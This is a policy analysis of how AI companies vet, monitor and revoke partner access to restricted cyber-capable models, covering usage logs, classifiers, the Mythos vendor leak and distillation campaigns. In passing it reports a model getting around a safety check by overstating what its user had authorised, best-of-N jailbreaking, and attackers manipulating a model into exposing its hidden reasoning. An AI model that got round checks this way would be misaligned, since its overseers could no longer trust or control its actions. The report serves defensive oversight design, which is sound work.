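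A shared list would also spread mistakes. In the forum post *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user says they had approved access for over a month, lost it through a fault at OpenAI, and then failed the new identity check. Support staff reportedly said they couldn't restore the old approval or change the new result. OpenAI has apologised for the fault and says it reviews people who reapply under its current rules, without guaranteeing approval. This is one person's account, and the refusal may have been correct. But a refusal like this on a shared list could cost the user access at every company that uses the list, so any such list needs an appeals process.

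Ownership is a bigger gap, because the details Anthropic asks organisations to prepare include a name, address and registration number but not the owners' names. A sanctioned company could set up a subsidiary abroad and pass that part of the check with genuine papers. Know Your Business checks at banks usually cover the owners, so OpenAI may be ahead here, depending on what it asks Persona to look for. Providers could require every organisation to name anyone who owns more than a quarter of it, and check those names against sanctions lists.

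Approvals also go out of date. If 5% of partner companies changed owners each year, about 14% of those admitted today would have unvetted owners after three years. OpenAI's biology customers must report such changes, but a buyer with bad intentions won't. Anthropic can review a partner at any time, but its rules set no expiry date for approvals. Annual renewal would require each partner to prove again who owns it and who uses the model, and the supplier could remove unclaimed accounts.

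### Large American firms first

The main objection to these programs is that they favour American companies that are already rich and well known. All 11 of Glasswing's outside launch partners and all 17 companies on OpenAI's April list have their headquarters in the United States. Axios calls the two AI companies "kingmakers", because a security firm with the best model may find flaws that its competitors can't. The AI companies also sell this access, so their commercial interests can influence whom they admit.

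Carter and Butchello warn that tests of an applicant's legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access may need a paid bug bounty program that has run for a year, or a formal security certificate. A skilled researcher working alone can't get Red Team Access.

Anthropic and OpenAI can reply that they started with the partners whose work protects the most people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Peru gets the fix too. This is a good reason to admit Microsoft first, but admitting Microsoft doesn't help with software that only the clinic uses, or with a badly configured server.

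The programs have also become more international. The June expansion of Glasswing covered more than 15 countries. Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing* reports the first British partner, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* describes a few unnamed Indian ones. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue. But academics outside the United States are still at a disadvantage with GPT-Rosalind, because OpenAI's plan for university laboratories, which includes free places, is open only to American universities. A laboratory in Kenya, for example, would have to apply as an organisation with a business contract.

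AI companies also subsidise access for some defenders. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and community banks, and aimed to spend it within six months. It started with the United States and planned to include partner countries within weeks. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value and may win future customers, but they remove the price barrier for a small utility.

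Small defenders can also get the results without applying for the model. By September OpenAI's partners were offering more than 35 products and services built on its security models, and Anthropic lets business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. For a hospital with two IT staff, a list of suggested fixes is probably more useful than a model that writes exploits. But an independent researcher may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, which these products don't allow.

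Carter and Butchello's interviewees suggest more flexible criteria, and one wants a person rather than an automated check to judge unusual cases. That would help a good researcher with an odd CV, but each application would take longer, and high demand is already delaying Anthropic's Red Team reviews. Flexible criteria would also make it easier for a front company to get through with an invented story. Sponsorship seems the better compromise for foreign and independent researchers, if some respected institutions are willing to take responsibility for people they don't employ.

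## What can usage logs show about a partner's purpose?

After a partner passes vetting, the usage log is the supplier's main evidence of how the partner uses the model. The log can cover every request, and the supplier can often tell from it that a partner has strayed from the work it described. Proving that the partner kept to that work is rarely possible from the log alone, because whether a request serves a repair or an attack usually depends on facts outside the log, such as who owns the system.

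### What the supplier can record

Besides prompts and answers, a hosted model's log can show how many requests each account sends and when. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, normally for up to 30 days, which can also include its classifiers' outputs. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for every Mythos and Fable model. Anthropic may keep sessions that its automated systems flag for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

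Logs are less complete when the model acts through tools. Some tools run on the supplier's machines, but others, such as the command line, run on the partner's. The model writes a command, and the partner's software runs it and sends back the result. The log contains the command and the result, but no independent record of what the partner's machine did. A dishonest partner could run the command against a different target or edit the result.

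Even so, a supplier can learn a lot about an ordinary customer from a log. The hospital-software company's log might show one engineer sending 200 requests during office hours, mostly about a module that schedules scans. If the same account sent 6,000 requests one night about a bank's payment system, the supplier would have good reason to ask why.

### Flagged or blocked

When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April, it monitored their requests but did not block them. Its classifiers were designed to detect three categories of requests. "Prohibited use" covers work that is almost never legitimate, such as developing a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. "High risk dual use" covers work such as writing exploits, which has some legitimate uses but could do serious harm. "Dual use" covers work that is usually legitimate, such as looking for flaws.

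Anthropic said it could leave all three categories unblocked because the release was so small and targeted. For models on general release, it planned to block the first category and much or most of the second. It has since described the partners' versions less precisely. It said Mythos 5 had the "relevant safeguards lifted", while its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 refers to "more permissive safeguards", which could still block some requests.

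OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that approved users got fewer refusals, but the safeguards still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group could use GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which refused fewer requests and came with stricter identity checks and monitoring for misuse.

OpenAI illustrates the difference with an identically worded request made at two levels of access. The user asks the model to try an exploit on a live web address, without identifying its owner. With ordinary trusted access, GPT-5.5 declines and offers to help check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to attack the address and collect the output, then tests it on a local copy of the vulnerable software.

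Flagging a request lets legitimate work continue, but it protects people only if someone follows up in time, whereas a block works even if nobody reads the log. Flagging seems right for exploits, because defenders need them to test fixes. It is harder to justify for worms, because Anthropic expects legitimate uses to be very rare, and a partner that needed to build one could ask for an exception.

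### From a flag to a decision

A supplier can detect some misuse only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Sending 300 versions in an hour is plainly an attack on the safeguards, even though any one of them may look like just an odd question.

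Suppose a classifier flags the hospital-software company for writing an exploit against a library that displays medical images. One flag means little, because the company has permission to test its products. But if the supplier's system groups the flag with the account's other requests and finds six more exploits, along with a request to hide them from a server's security monitoring, a person should review the account.

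By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations the company retains under this policy. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after one is flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

In the example, the reviewer notices that the company doesn't need to hide an exploit to repair its own library, so she asks for an explanation. The company may produce a contract in which a hospital requests a realistic break-in test, including an attempt to evade its monitoring. The supplier then has to check whether the program allows this company to work for customers. If the company has no explanation, the supplier can narrow the company's permissions or close the account.

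The contract decides the case, and the log gave the reviewer a reason to ask for it.

### Why the same request can mean repair or attack

A usage log can cover every use, while arms inspections cover only a small sample of shipments. It also contains evidence about the use itself, which Golden Sentry inspections don't look for.

Usage logs can show what a partner did without settling why. A travel log for Guatemala's American Jeeps would have placed them outside the US embassy, but it could not have settled whether their crews were there to protect people or to intimidate them. Similarly, OpenAI pointed out in February that someone who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may want to fix the flaws or to exploit them. The model also can't check whether the code belongs to the user.

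A model's willingness to help doesn't prove that the work was authorised. In Anthropic's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than the company's Opus 5 model to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. During internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally got around a safety check by overstating what its user had authorised. Anthropic found this and a few related behaviours in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, but a supplier still shouldn't rely on the model to question a partner's authority.

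Logs are therefore much better evidence against a stated purpose than for one. A log showing the hospital-software company working on a bank's payment code would contradict what the company promised. But if the company works on an open-source library that it shares with a competitor, the log is consistent with both a repair and an attack.

A supplier can learn more by checking what the company did after the model found the flaws, because a repair usually leaves evidence. The company would have changed its code or reported the flaw to the volunteers who maintain the library. If the model found 40 flaws in March and the company had fixed or reported 38 of them by June, repair was probably the main purpose. The supplier could ask about the other two. These fixes and reports are better evidence than the wording of the requests, though they don't rule out that an employee also sold a copy of the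 list.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose partners run a million sessions, of which 10 involve misuse. The supplier's classifier detects 95% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions. It would flag nine or ten of the bad sessions and about 10,000 honest ones. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flagged session would need most of a working year to read them all.

The supplier could instead judge each partner on its whole record. Suppose two of its 200 partners misuse the model, and its review detects 90% of misusing partners and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

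| | Judging each session | Judging each partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number judged | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Number involving misuse | 10 | 2 |
| Misuse detected | 95% | 90% |
| Honest cases wrongly flagged | 1% | 5% |
| Correct flags | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| False flags | About 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Chance that a flag is correct | About 1 in 1,050 | About 1 in 6.5 |

The second test is less accurate in both respects, but its flags are far more useful because misuse is more common among partners (one in 100) than among sessions (one in 100,000). A flagged partner is therefore much more likely than a flagged session to be a real case of misuse. A supplier can easily investigate 12 partners, but it should question them before suspending any, since ten of them are probably innocent.

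An accurate review is hard to build because counting flags isn't enough to identify a partner misusing its access. Suppose 200 partners run a million sessions, spread evenly, and 1% of legitimate sessions are falsely flagged. Each partner runs 5,000 sessions, so an honest one would have about 50 false flags, and one with five bad sessions would have about 55. Chance alone would commonly make honest partners' totals vary by about seven, so the guilty partner wouldn't stand out. Reviewers would have to look at what the flagged sessions were about and whether they fitted the partner's declared work.

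A false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic. Fable 5's classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, and Anthropic says they caught some harmless requests. Most Fable users aren't security professionals. In a program for people whose job is to find security flaws, a classifier that detects flaw-finding will constantly flag routine work.

Suppliers also need to know how much misuse their classifiers miss, and they can't learn that by reading only flagged sessions. Randomly sampling unflagged sessions would help little when misuse is this rare, because a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. A better test is for the supplier's own staff to pose as a partner, stage violations and count how many the reviewers catch. This would give a detection rate, but only for the kinds of violation the staff thought of.

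### Missing logs

The supplier deletes sessions after thirty days unless something flags them, which may be too soon to trace an attack to a partner. An exploit written in March may not appear in an attack until June, and unless something flagged the session earlier, the supplier could not find out which partner, if any, had produced it.

With zero data retention, classifiers can still check each request as it passes, but there is no stored session to review later. Anthropic therefore rules out zero data retention for Mythos models unless it expressly authorises an exception. Anthropic says its temporary zero-retention option for eligible businesses covers only the Fable models. The 30-day rule doesn't apply to the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models, which are also part of the Cyber Verification Program.

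OpenAI warned early on that users of its most permissive security models might face limits on zero data retention. It can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer to investigate a severe risk, and then keep and read the content its classifiers flag. OpenAI gives the customer written notice first, which is fair to innocent customers but also lets a guilty one stop the misuse before OpenAI starts keeping content.

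Access through another company's cloud creates a different gap. The 30-day rule still applies on Amazon's Bedrock service and Google Cloud's equivalent, but the cloud company keeps the data. Amazon and Google are also partners in Project Glasswing, so if Amazon's security team used Mythos through Amazon's own cloud, Amazon would hold the record of its own work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) acknowledges that the company may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request that arrives through a third party.

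Partners have good reasons to keep their work confidential. Banks and law firms handle information that outsiders may not legally see. In security work, a month of Mythos logs would contain details of unfixed flaws in software that millions of people use, and anyone who stole those logs would have much of what the program exists to keep from attackers. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that a court can also demand stored data, and that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the retention rule.

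### Letting the customer hold the log

Both companies have responded with systems that look for misuse across many requests while the customer keeps control of the content. OpenAI's is called Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In both systems, software scans the stored requests, but the companies send the results to different people.

| Arrangement | Who holds the content | Who learns of a flag | Who can read the flagged content |
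| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's standard rule for Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud company | Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer | The customer's staff |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer, and OpenAI in outline | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

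Anthropic's system sends flags directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. This works well against a rogue employee, because the employer knows who was supposed to be testing what and has a strong interest in stopping misuse of its account. But if the company itself is breaking the rules, the warning goes to the violator. This is still a little better than when Ukraine counted its own American missiles, since Anthropic supplies the detector, but the customer decides what to do about the result.

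Anthropic designed the system for business customers in general, not specifically for vetted partners. But FIS, a financial technology company that tests Anthropic's models on its own systems through Glasswing, expects to use the system to expand that work. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, FIS welcomes the prospect of "routing flags directly to our security team". If vetted partners adopt the system, Anthropic should at least receive notice of each serious flag and how the partner resolved it.

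According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives a notice of this kind, which gives the category and severity of an alert, and can take action against the account. The customer can look up the details in its own records and share them if it wants to appeal. The notice's usefulness depends on who the customer is. A high-severity alert for exploit development would be alarming from a hospital's billing department but routine from a penetration-testing firm.

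When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* examined the two plans, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the specific criteria its software uses to classify an activity as unsafe. Keeping the criteria secret makes some sense, since violators would use them to avoid detection, but an auditor could test the detector without publishing them.

### Findings that leave the program

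Usage logs don't show what a partner does with an answer after receiving it. In Glasswing's first weeks, the rules partly made up for this by requiring partners to keep their findings inside the program, so if a finding turned up elsewhere, somebody had probably broken the rules.

Anthropic told reporters that the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and attracting attackers if people knew they were taking part. But the rule also kept warnings from reaching organisations outside the program. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

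The looser terms that Anthropic introduced in May still require partners to follow responsible disclosure, which Quartz describes as allowing enough time for a fix and withholding details that attackers could use. Banks with access to Mythos were also passing findings to smaller banks that had no access.

The change helps those smaller banks, but to recognise a violation the supplier now needs to know who received a finding, when, and whether a fix was available. Partners could record this in a short register with an entry for each finding they share. If an exploit later turned up in an attack, investigators would know which recipients to ask about. A partner that secretly sold an exploit would leave it out of the register, but the omission would break a clear rule, which is easier to prove than a bad motive.

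### Declaring the work in advance

Suppliers could make logs more informative by asking partners to list the code, products and web addresses they intend to work on, and the dates of any penetration tests. OpenAI already lists "approved-use scoping" among its controls on GPT-5.5-Cyber, and expects to widen access as it becomes more confident about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission.

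The hospital-software company could start its list of targets with its software bill of materials, an inventory of all the components in a product. A reviewer could then ignore most flags about listed components and concentrate on sessions about anything else. However, an attack on a competitor through a shared component would still look like approved work. A company under attack also can't predict what it will need to examine, so it should be able to add a target immediately with a stated reason and answer questions later.

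For a web address, the supplier can also ask the partner to prove its authority by publishing a random code the supplier provides at that address, which only someone who controls the site can do. Companies that issue security certificates for websites use the same test. If the partner is testing a customer's system, the customer can publish the code. In OpenAI's live web address example, this test would have shown who controlled the target before the model wrote the attack.

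The test doesn't work for source code, because anyone can have a copy of an open-source library. A partner that runs the tools on its own machines could also prove that it controls one address and then attack another. The supplier could prevent this by running the riskiest tests from its own network and refusing to connect to unlisted addresses. Partners would then have to let the supplier's machines into their systems, and many would reasonably refuse to do so for anything but public websites.

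### Checking a log without reading all of it

If the partner holds the log, the supplier needs to know that nobody has altered it. The supplier could keep a cryptographic hash of each request and answer. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover a long conversation from its hash. The partner could store the text for two years while the supplier stored only the hashes.

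An auditor could then pick 50 sessions at random and ask the partner for the text. If the partner had edited a session, the text wouldn't match the supplier's hash, and if it had deleted one, the supplier would have a hash with no text. The program's rules could treat missing text as a violation in itself, but they should allow for a few missing sessions because partners might fear losing access over an accidental storage failure.

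This wouldn't differ much from current practice. Anthropic already keeps hashes of requests for a short time as part of one diagnostic feature it offers to customers with zero data retention. It also stores transcripts of some coding sessions for six years by default, so that customers can retrieve them through its compliance service. Two years of storage is therefore feasible, and the main obstacle is getting partners to agree.

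Auditors might not need to read most of the text either. With confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't see into. Through remote attestation, the processor signs a statement identifying the program it ran. The supplier and the partner could agree on a program that compares each session with the partner's declared targets. The auditor would learn, for example, that 14 of 5,000 sessions fell outside those targets, and would know that nobody had swapped the program for a more lenient one.

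In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that such methods can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He also lists unsolved problems, including software updates and appeals. Each time the supplier improves its detector, someone has to inspect the new version before the processor's statement can be trusted. Appeals are harder because a partner contesting a flag may have to reveal the work it was trying to keep private. For the 14 sessions, the partner and the supplier could agree in advance on a reviewer with the right legal clearance, who would read the text on the partner's premises and ask the owners of the systems whether they had given permission.

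## How does restricted access reach people who were never approved?

A usage log records which account sent a request, but several people can use one account. Sharing a login is a transfer violation, and failing to protect one is a security violation. In the best-known case, outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld from the public, on the day the company announced it.

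### The Mythos leak

Anthropic announced its Mythos model and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. A handful of people in a private Discord channel gained access to the model that same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The channel's members collect information about unreleased AI models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. The group got in partly through that person's access at an outside vendor.

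The public found out two weeks later, on 21 April, because a source told Bloomberg, asking for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, so its access evidently lasted at least about two weeks. Nobody has said publicly when it ended.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. The wording suggests that Anthropic heard about the group from Bloomberg, though it may have known earlier and not disclosed it.

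The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used Mythos for harmless tasks. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the group avoided hacking partly to escape detection. A classifier that looks for exploits would have had nothing to flag. The AI Track article also says someone connected to the group claimed that the group could use other unreleased models.

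Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of its inquiry. VKTR reported that, as of April, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reported that it was also unclear which vendor was involved. Other AI companies may use the same vendor, and without a published account they can't tell whether they have the same weakness.

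David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random Discord forum had the model, China must already have it. He offered no evidence. The Discord group had help from an insider, and a foreign intelligence service would first have had to find one too, though a service with money and patience probably could.

### One approval, many users

Lindner's better argument was that the number of people with access made a leak nearly inevitable. Glasswing had only about 50 organisations at the time, but thousands of people inside them probably had access, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

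Suppose each of 50 organisations gives the model to 100 people, and each person has a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of the 5,000 does so in a given year is over 99%. If better training cuts each person's risk to one in 10,000, the chance is still 39%. Also limiting each organisation to 25 people, as Anthropic now does for its most sensitive tier, would lower it to about 12%. A cap on users may therefore reduce this risk as much as another round of vetting.

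Anthropic approves an organisation, and the organisation decides who uses the model. The hospital-software company might give logins to its engineers, two contractors from a staffing agency and a server that runs tests overnight. If it uses Mythos through Amazon's cloud, its administrators can create and remove logins there. Anthropic has vetted the company but not the contractors, and may not know their names.

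Hosted access can reach a new person whenever an administrator adds a login or someone shares a password. Arms inspectors would call this a problem with the chain of custody, the record of everyone who has held an item between the supplier and the final user. Sharing access, unlike transferring a missile, doesn't involve moving a numbered object from one store to another.

In the Mythos case, the weak point was a vendor working for Anthropic. Nobody has shown that any Glasswing partner broke its promises, so stricter vetting of partners such as Apple or Microsoft would not have helped. AI companies often give outside firms early access to models for work such as testing, and those firms may get a version with fewer safeguards than any customer has.

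A supplier may know little about such a firm's systems, as a separate set of incidents shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computers during hacking tests. One outside evaluation partner had built all the tests. It was supposed to run them in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error left the models online. The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

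One of those four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August at the earliest. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the relevant ones. No unapproved person got access to a model, so this wasn't diversion. But Anthropic took months to discover that its partner's test system was connected to the internet, even though it had the transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security".

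### Servers that went to China

Exporters of weapons and chips have long had trouble with middlemen. Some are honest dealers, but others exist for transshipment, which means routing goods through a third country to hide their destination.

In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly reached China through a Southeast Asian company whose orders looked like ordinary business with a permitted country.

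Like the Mythos leak, the scheme allegedly involved people on the supplier's side. End-user checks focus on the buyer, so they are poorly suited to catching a salesman who knows where the servers are really going or a contractor who lets friends use a model.

When servers are diverted to China, an inspector could find empty racks in the buyer's warehouse, which is why the conspirators allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers. Sharing a login takes nothing away from the approved user. The contractor in the Mythos case could presumably go on working as before, and an auditor who checked the contractor's credentials would have found them in order. An AI supplier therefore has to look for extra users rather than missing goods.

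Every request from the Discord group had to reach a machine that Anthropic or one of its suppliers ran, so evidence of the group's access existed from the first day, and someone who knew what to look for could have found it.

### Resold and stolen accounts

Criminals can also buy access. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The agency said attacks have become cheaper, largely because attackers can combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets other programs use a model, and these resellers sell time on accounts without the AI company's permission.

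Martin's report of the warning doesn't mention restricted models, and the resellers were most likely offering ordinary accounts. The NCSC also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so they don't seem to need Mythos yet.

The hacking software has itself been diverted from its intended use. The NCSC says its makers originally designed it for red teaming, or authorised break-in tests. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Anyone with a copy can use it for any purpose, and no supplier can stop them by closing an account.

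Less is publicly known about stolen logins for restricted models. The NCSC warned that attackers using AI can find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. The warning was about organisations' security in general, but it applies equally to a key for an AI account. A partner that leaves one in published code may have very little time to notice before an attacker finds it.

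Reselling a vetted account would probably be more profitable per customer than reselling an ordinary one, but also riskier. If 40 customers shared one account, its log would show unrelated projects at all hours. A partner who sold access to a single careful buyer would be much harder to catch, particularly if the buyer did work similar to the partner's own.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

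Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation campaigns, in which they collect its answers and train another model on them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes one such campaign. The attackers wanted the model's protected reasoning, the private working it produces before it answers. They manipulated the model into reproducing that reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its stored conversations.

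Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first saw a little of this activity on 1 July. It saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the activity on people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, but published no technical evidence. It was unsure whether all of the activity was connected.

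In those two days, the average user sent only four suspicious prompts, so nobody looking at a single account would have seen much wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* makes the same point about a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which seems harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The US government says the practice is widespread. In April, a White House memo accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts, which hide the real user, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three US agencies said six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had made millions of requests to American models, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports.

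These campaigns seem to have used ordinary accounts. Johnson, citing security experts, reports that Chinese companies buy individual accounts by the thousand on black and grey markets, and doesn't mention trusted access. A buyer who needs 15,000 accounts would struggle to get even a small fraction of them through vetting.

OpenAI has since made this kind of copying harder. In its own tests, attempts to extract a model's reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). 凤凰网's Chinese article *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that the company also bans thousands of linked accounts at a time, and tens of thousands in some weeks.

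Vetted accounts could become the next target because they return the answers about hacking that the public version withholds. The Chinese article also describes an OpenAI experiment in which copies of a small model trained on a stronger model's full reasoning generally did better on hacking tests than copies trained only on summaries and final answers. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects vetted accounts too, but a model may still learn a good deal from the answers alone.

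A vetted partner could also do this without thousands of accounts. An organisation with Red Team Access can have 75 users. If each sent 200 requests a day, a plausible number for a busy engineer, the total would be 15,000, almost as many as OpenAI saw from 4,000 users in two days. To detect this, the supplier would need to notice that the requests covered every kind of exploit, as a training set would, rather than focusing on the organisation's own products, as a real security team's would.

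### What would have stopped the Discord group?

Anthropic hasn't published whether the contractor had permission to use Mythos and shared it, or whether the contractor had access for some other job and the vendor's systems failed to keep Mythos separate. The Next Web's account fits the second possibility better, as does the group's claim to have reached other unreleased models. Suppliers can choose from several controls, but how well they would have worked in April depends on which possibility is true.

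| Control | If the contractor had permission to use Mythos | If the contractor's access was for other work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named users | Would have identified the contractor, but not stopped the sharing | Would have kept the group out, if the system checked the list for each model |
| Hardware-bound credentials | Would have stopped friends from logging in with a copied password or key | Little help, since the contractor's credential was genuine |
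| Limits on sub-access | No help, unless Anthropic had excluded the vendor | Would have kept the group out |
| Anomaly alerts | Might have caught several people using one login | Should have caught the first request |
| Duty to report loss | Only if the vendor had noticed | Only if the vendor had noticed |

A named-user system gives each person a separate login, and the supplier knows whose it is. If the vendor's staff shared one account, Anthropic would have had to work out which of them let the group in, whereas with separate logins it could have gone straight to the contractor. People are also less likely to share a login they know can be traced to them. Automated tools are harder to cover because no person is attached to them, so someone should be responsible for each tool.

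A hardware-bound credential stays inside a physical device, such as the security key that OpenAI requires from individual Daybreak Blue users. The device proves that it is present without revealing a secret that someone could copy. This works well against theft, but a contractor can still willingly log in and submit friends' questions, or let them control the computer remotely. Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys has the same weakness, because the contractor could pass on a new key each week.

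Limits on sub-access, the access that an approved organisation or vendor passes on to somebody else, look like the best protection, at least if the contractor's access was for other work. Under a strict rule, a vendor's employee could reach only the models that Anthropic had listed for a particular job. Anthropic already makes partners get approval before serving customers with Mythos, and it would be odd to control its own vendors less tightly. The rule would cause delays, since testers often need a new model at short notice.

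Anomaly alerts would have had to be based on who was asking, because the questions were harmless. A login suddenly used from three cities is suspicious whatever the requests are. So is a tester who spends two weeks on work unrelated to testing. Travel and shared office networks would cause false alarms, but if 1% of 5,000 users triggered one each week, the supplier would have 50 calls to make that week. A dishonest contractor would have an explanation prepared, so the supplier should also call the contractor's employer.

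A duty to report helps with honest mistakes. OpenAI requires its biology customers to report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours, which would give it a chance to act if a customer discovered that a laptop had been stolen or a key had leaked. In the Mythos case, the contractor had a strong incentive to keep quiet, and there is no public sign that the vendor knew.

Someone who knew about the Discord group's unauthorised access told Bloomberg. That person feared reprisal, and a contract between Anthropic and a vendor would not have protected them. Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws and promise not to sue them. An AI company could make the same offer to anyone who reports unauthorised access to a restricted model, including members of a group that is using it. This would mean paying some people who had taken part in the unauthorised access, but Anthropic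 might have heard about the Discord group on the second day instead of the fifteenth.

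## Can access be taken back once it has been granted?

An AI company can cut a partner off from a hosted model within hours, but the partner keeps whatever it has already made with the model. An arms exporter can't cut off a buyer in this way because the buyer already has the weapons, so the exporter's penalties apply mostly to the next delivery.

### Penalties in arms law

Under the Arms Export Control Act, a country that commits a "substantial violation" of its agreement loses its eligibility for American arms. According to GAO, a violation can be substantial because of the quantity of weapons involved or its consequences, so misuse of a single missile could be enough. A finding by either the President or Congress ends new sales and loans and stops deliveries of weapons already ordered. The country becomes eligible again once the President decides that the violation has stopped and accepts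 the country's assurances that it won't happen again.

According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the President nor Congress made this finding between 1976, when Congress rewrote the law, and March 2012. This is probably partly because the penalty is so severe. A finding ends almost the whole supply relationship, unless the President certifies that stopping cash sales and deliveries would significantly harm US security. He can't use that waiver if Congress made the finding, though he can veto the resolution that makes it.

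Officials can take milder steps, such as holding back a delivery or refusing a new order, without deciding whether anyone broke the rules. The Secretary of State can also revoke a commercial export licence without notice whenever he thinks it advisable.

Presidents have used these options, often briefly. In June 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor with American-made aircraft. The Reagan administration told Congress that Israel "may" have violated its agreement, held back 16 fighter jets, and released them about ten weeks later. In 1982, it suspended deliveries to Argentina over the invasion of the Falkland Islands and lifted the suspension in less than five months. A ban on selling cluster bombs to Israel lasted much longer, from July 1982 to November 1988. When Indonesia sent troops into East Timor in 1975, the Ford administration stopped accepting new orders for about seven months,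 but weapons Indonesia had already ordered kept arriving.

Private buyers are easier to punish. The State Department can deny a company's next licence or put it on a watch list, and BIS can add it to a public export blacklist. But S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had added nobody to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 by one think tank's count. BIS still fined American exporters during this period, but those fines did little to foreign buyers. It was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

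### Why delivered weapons stay delivered

A seller can recover a weapon only with the buyer's cooperation or by force. It can refuse to supply spare parts, which will eventually ground a fighter jet but has little effect on a rifle. Switzerland's freeze on arms exports to Lebanon stopped future purchases but did not recover the 31 missing guns.

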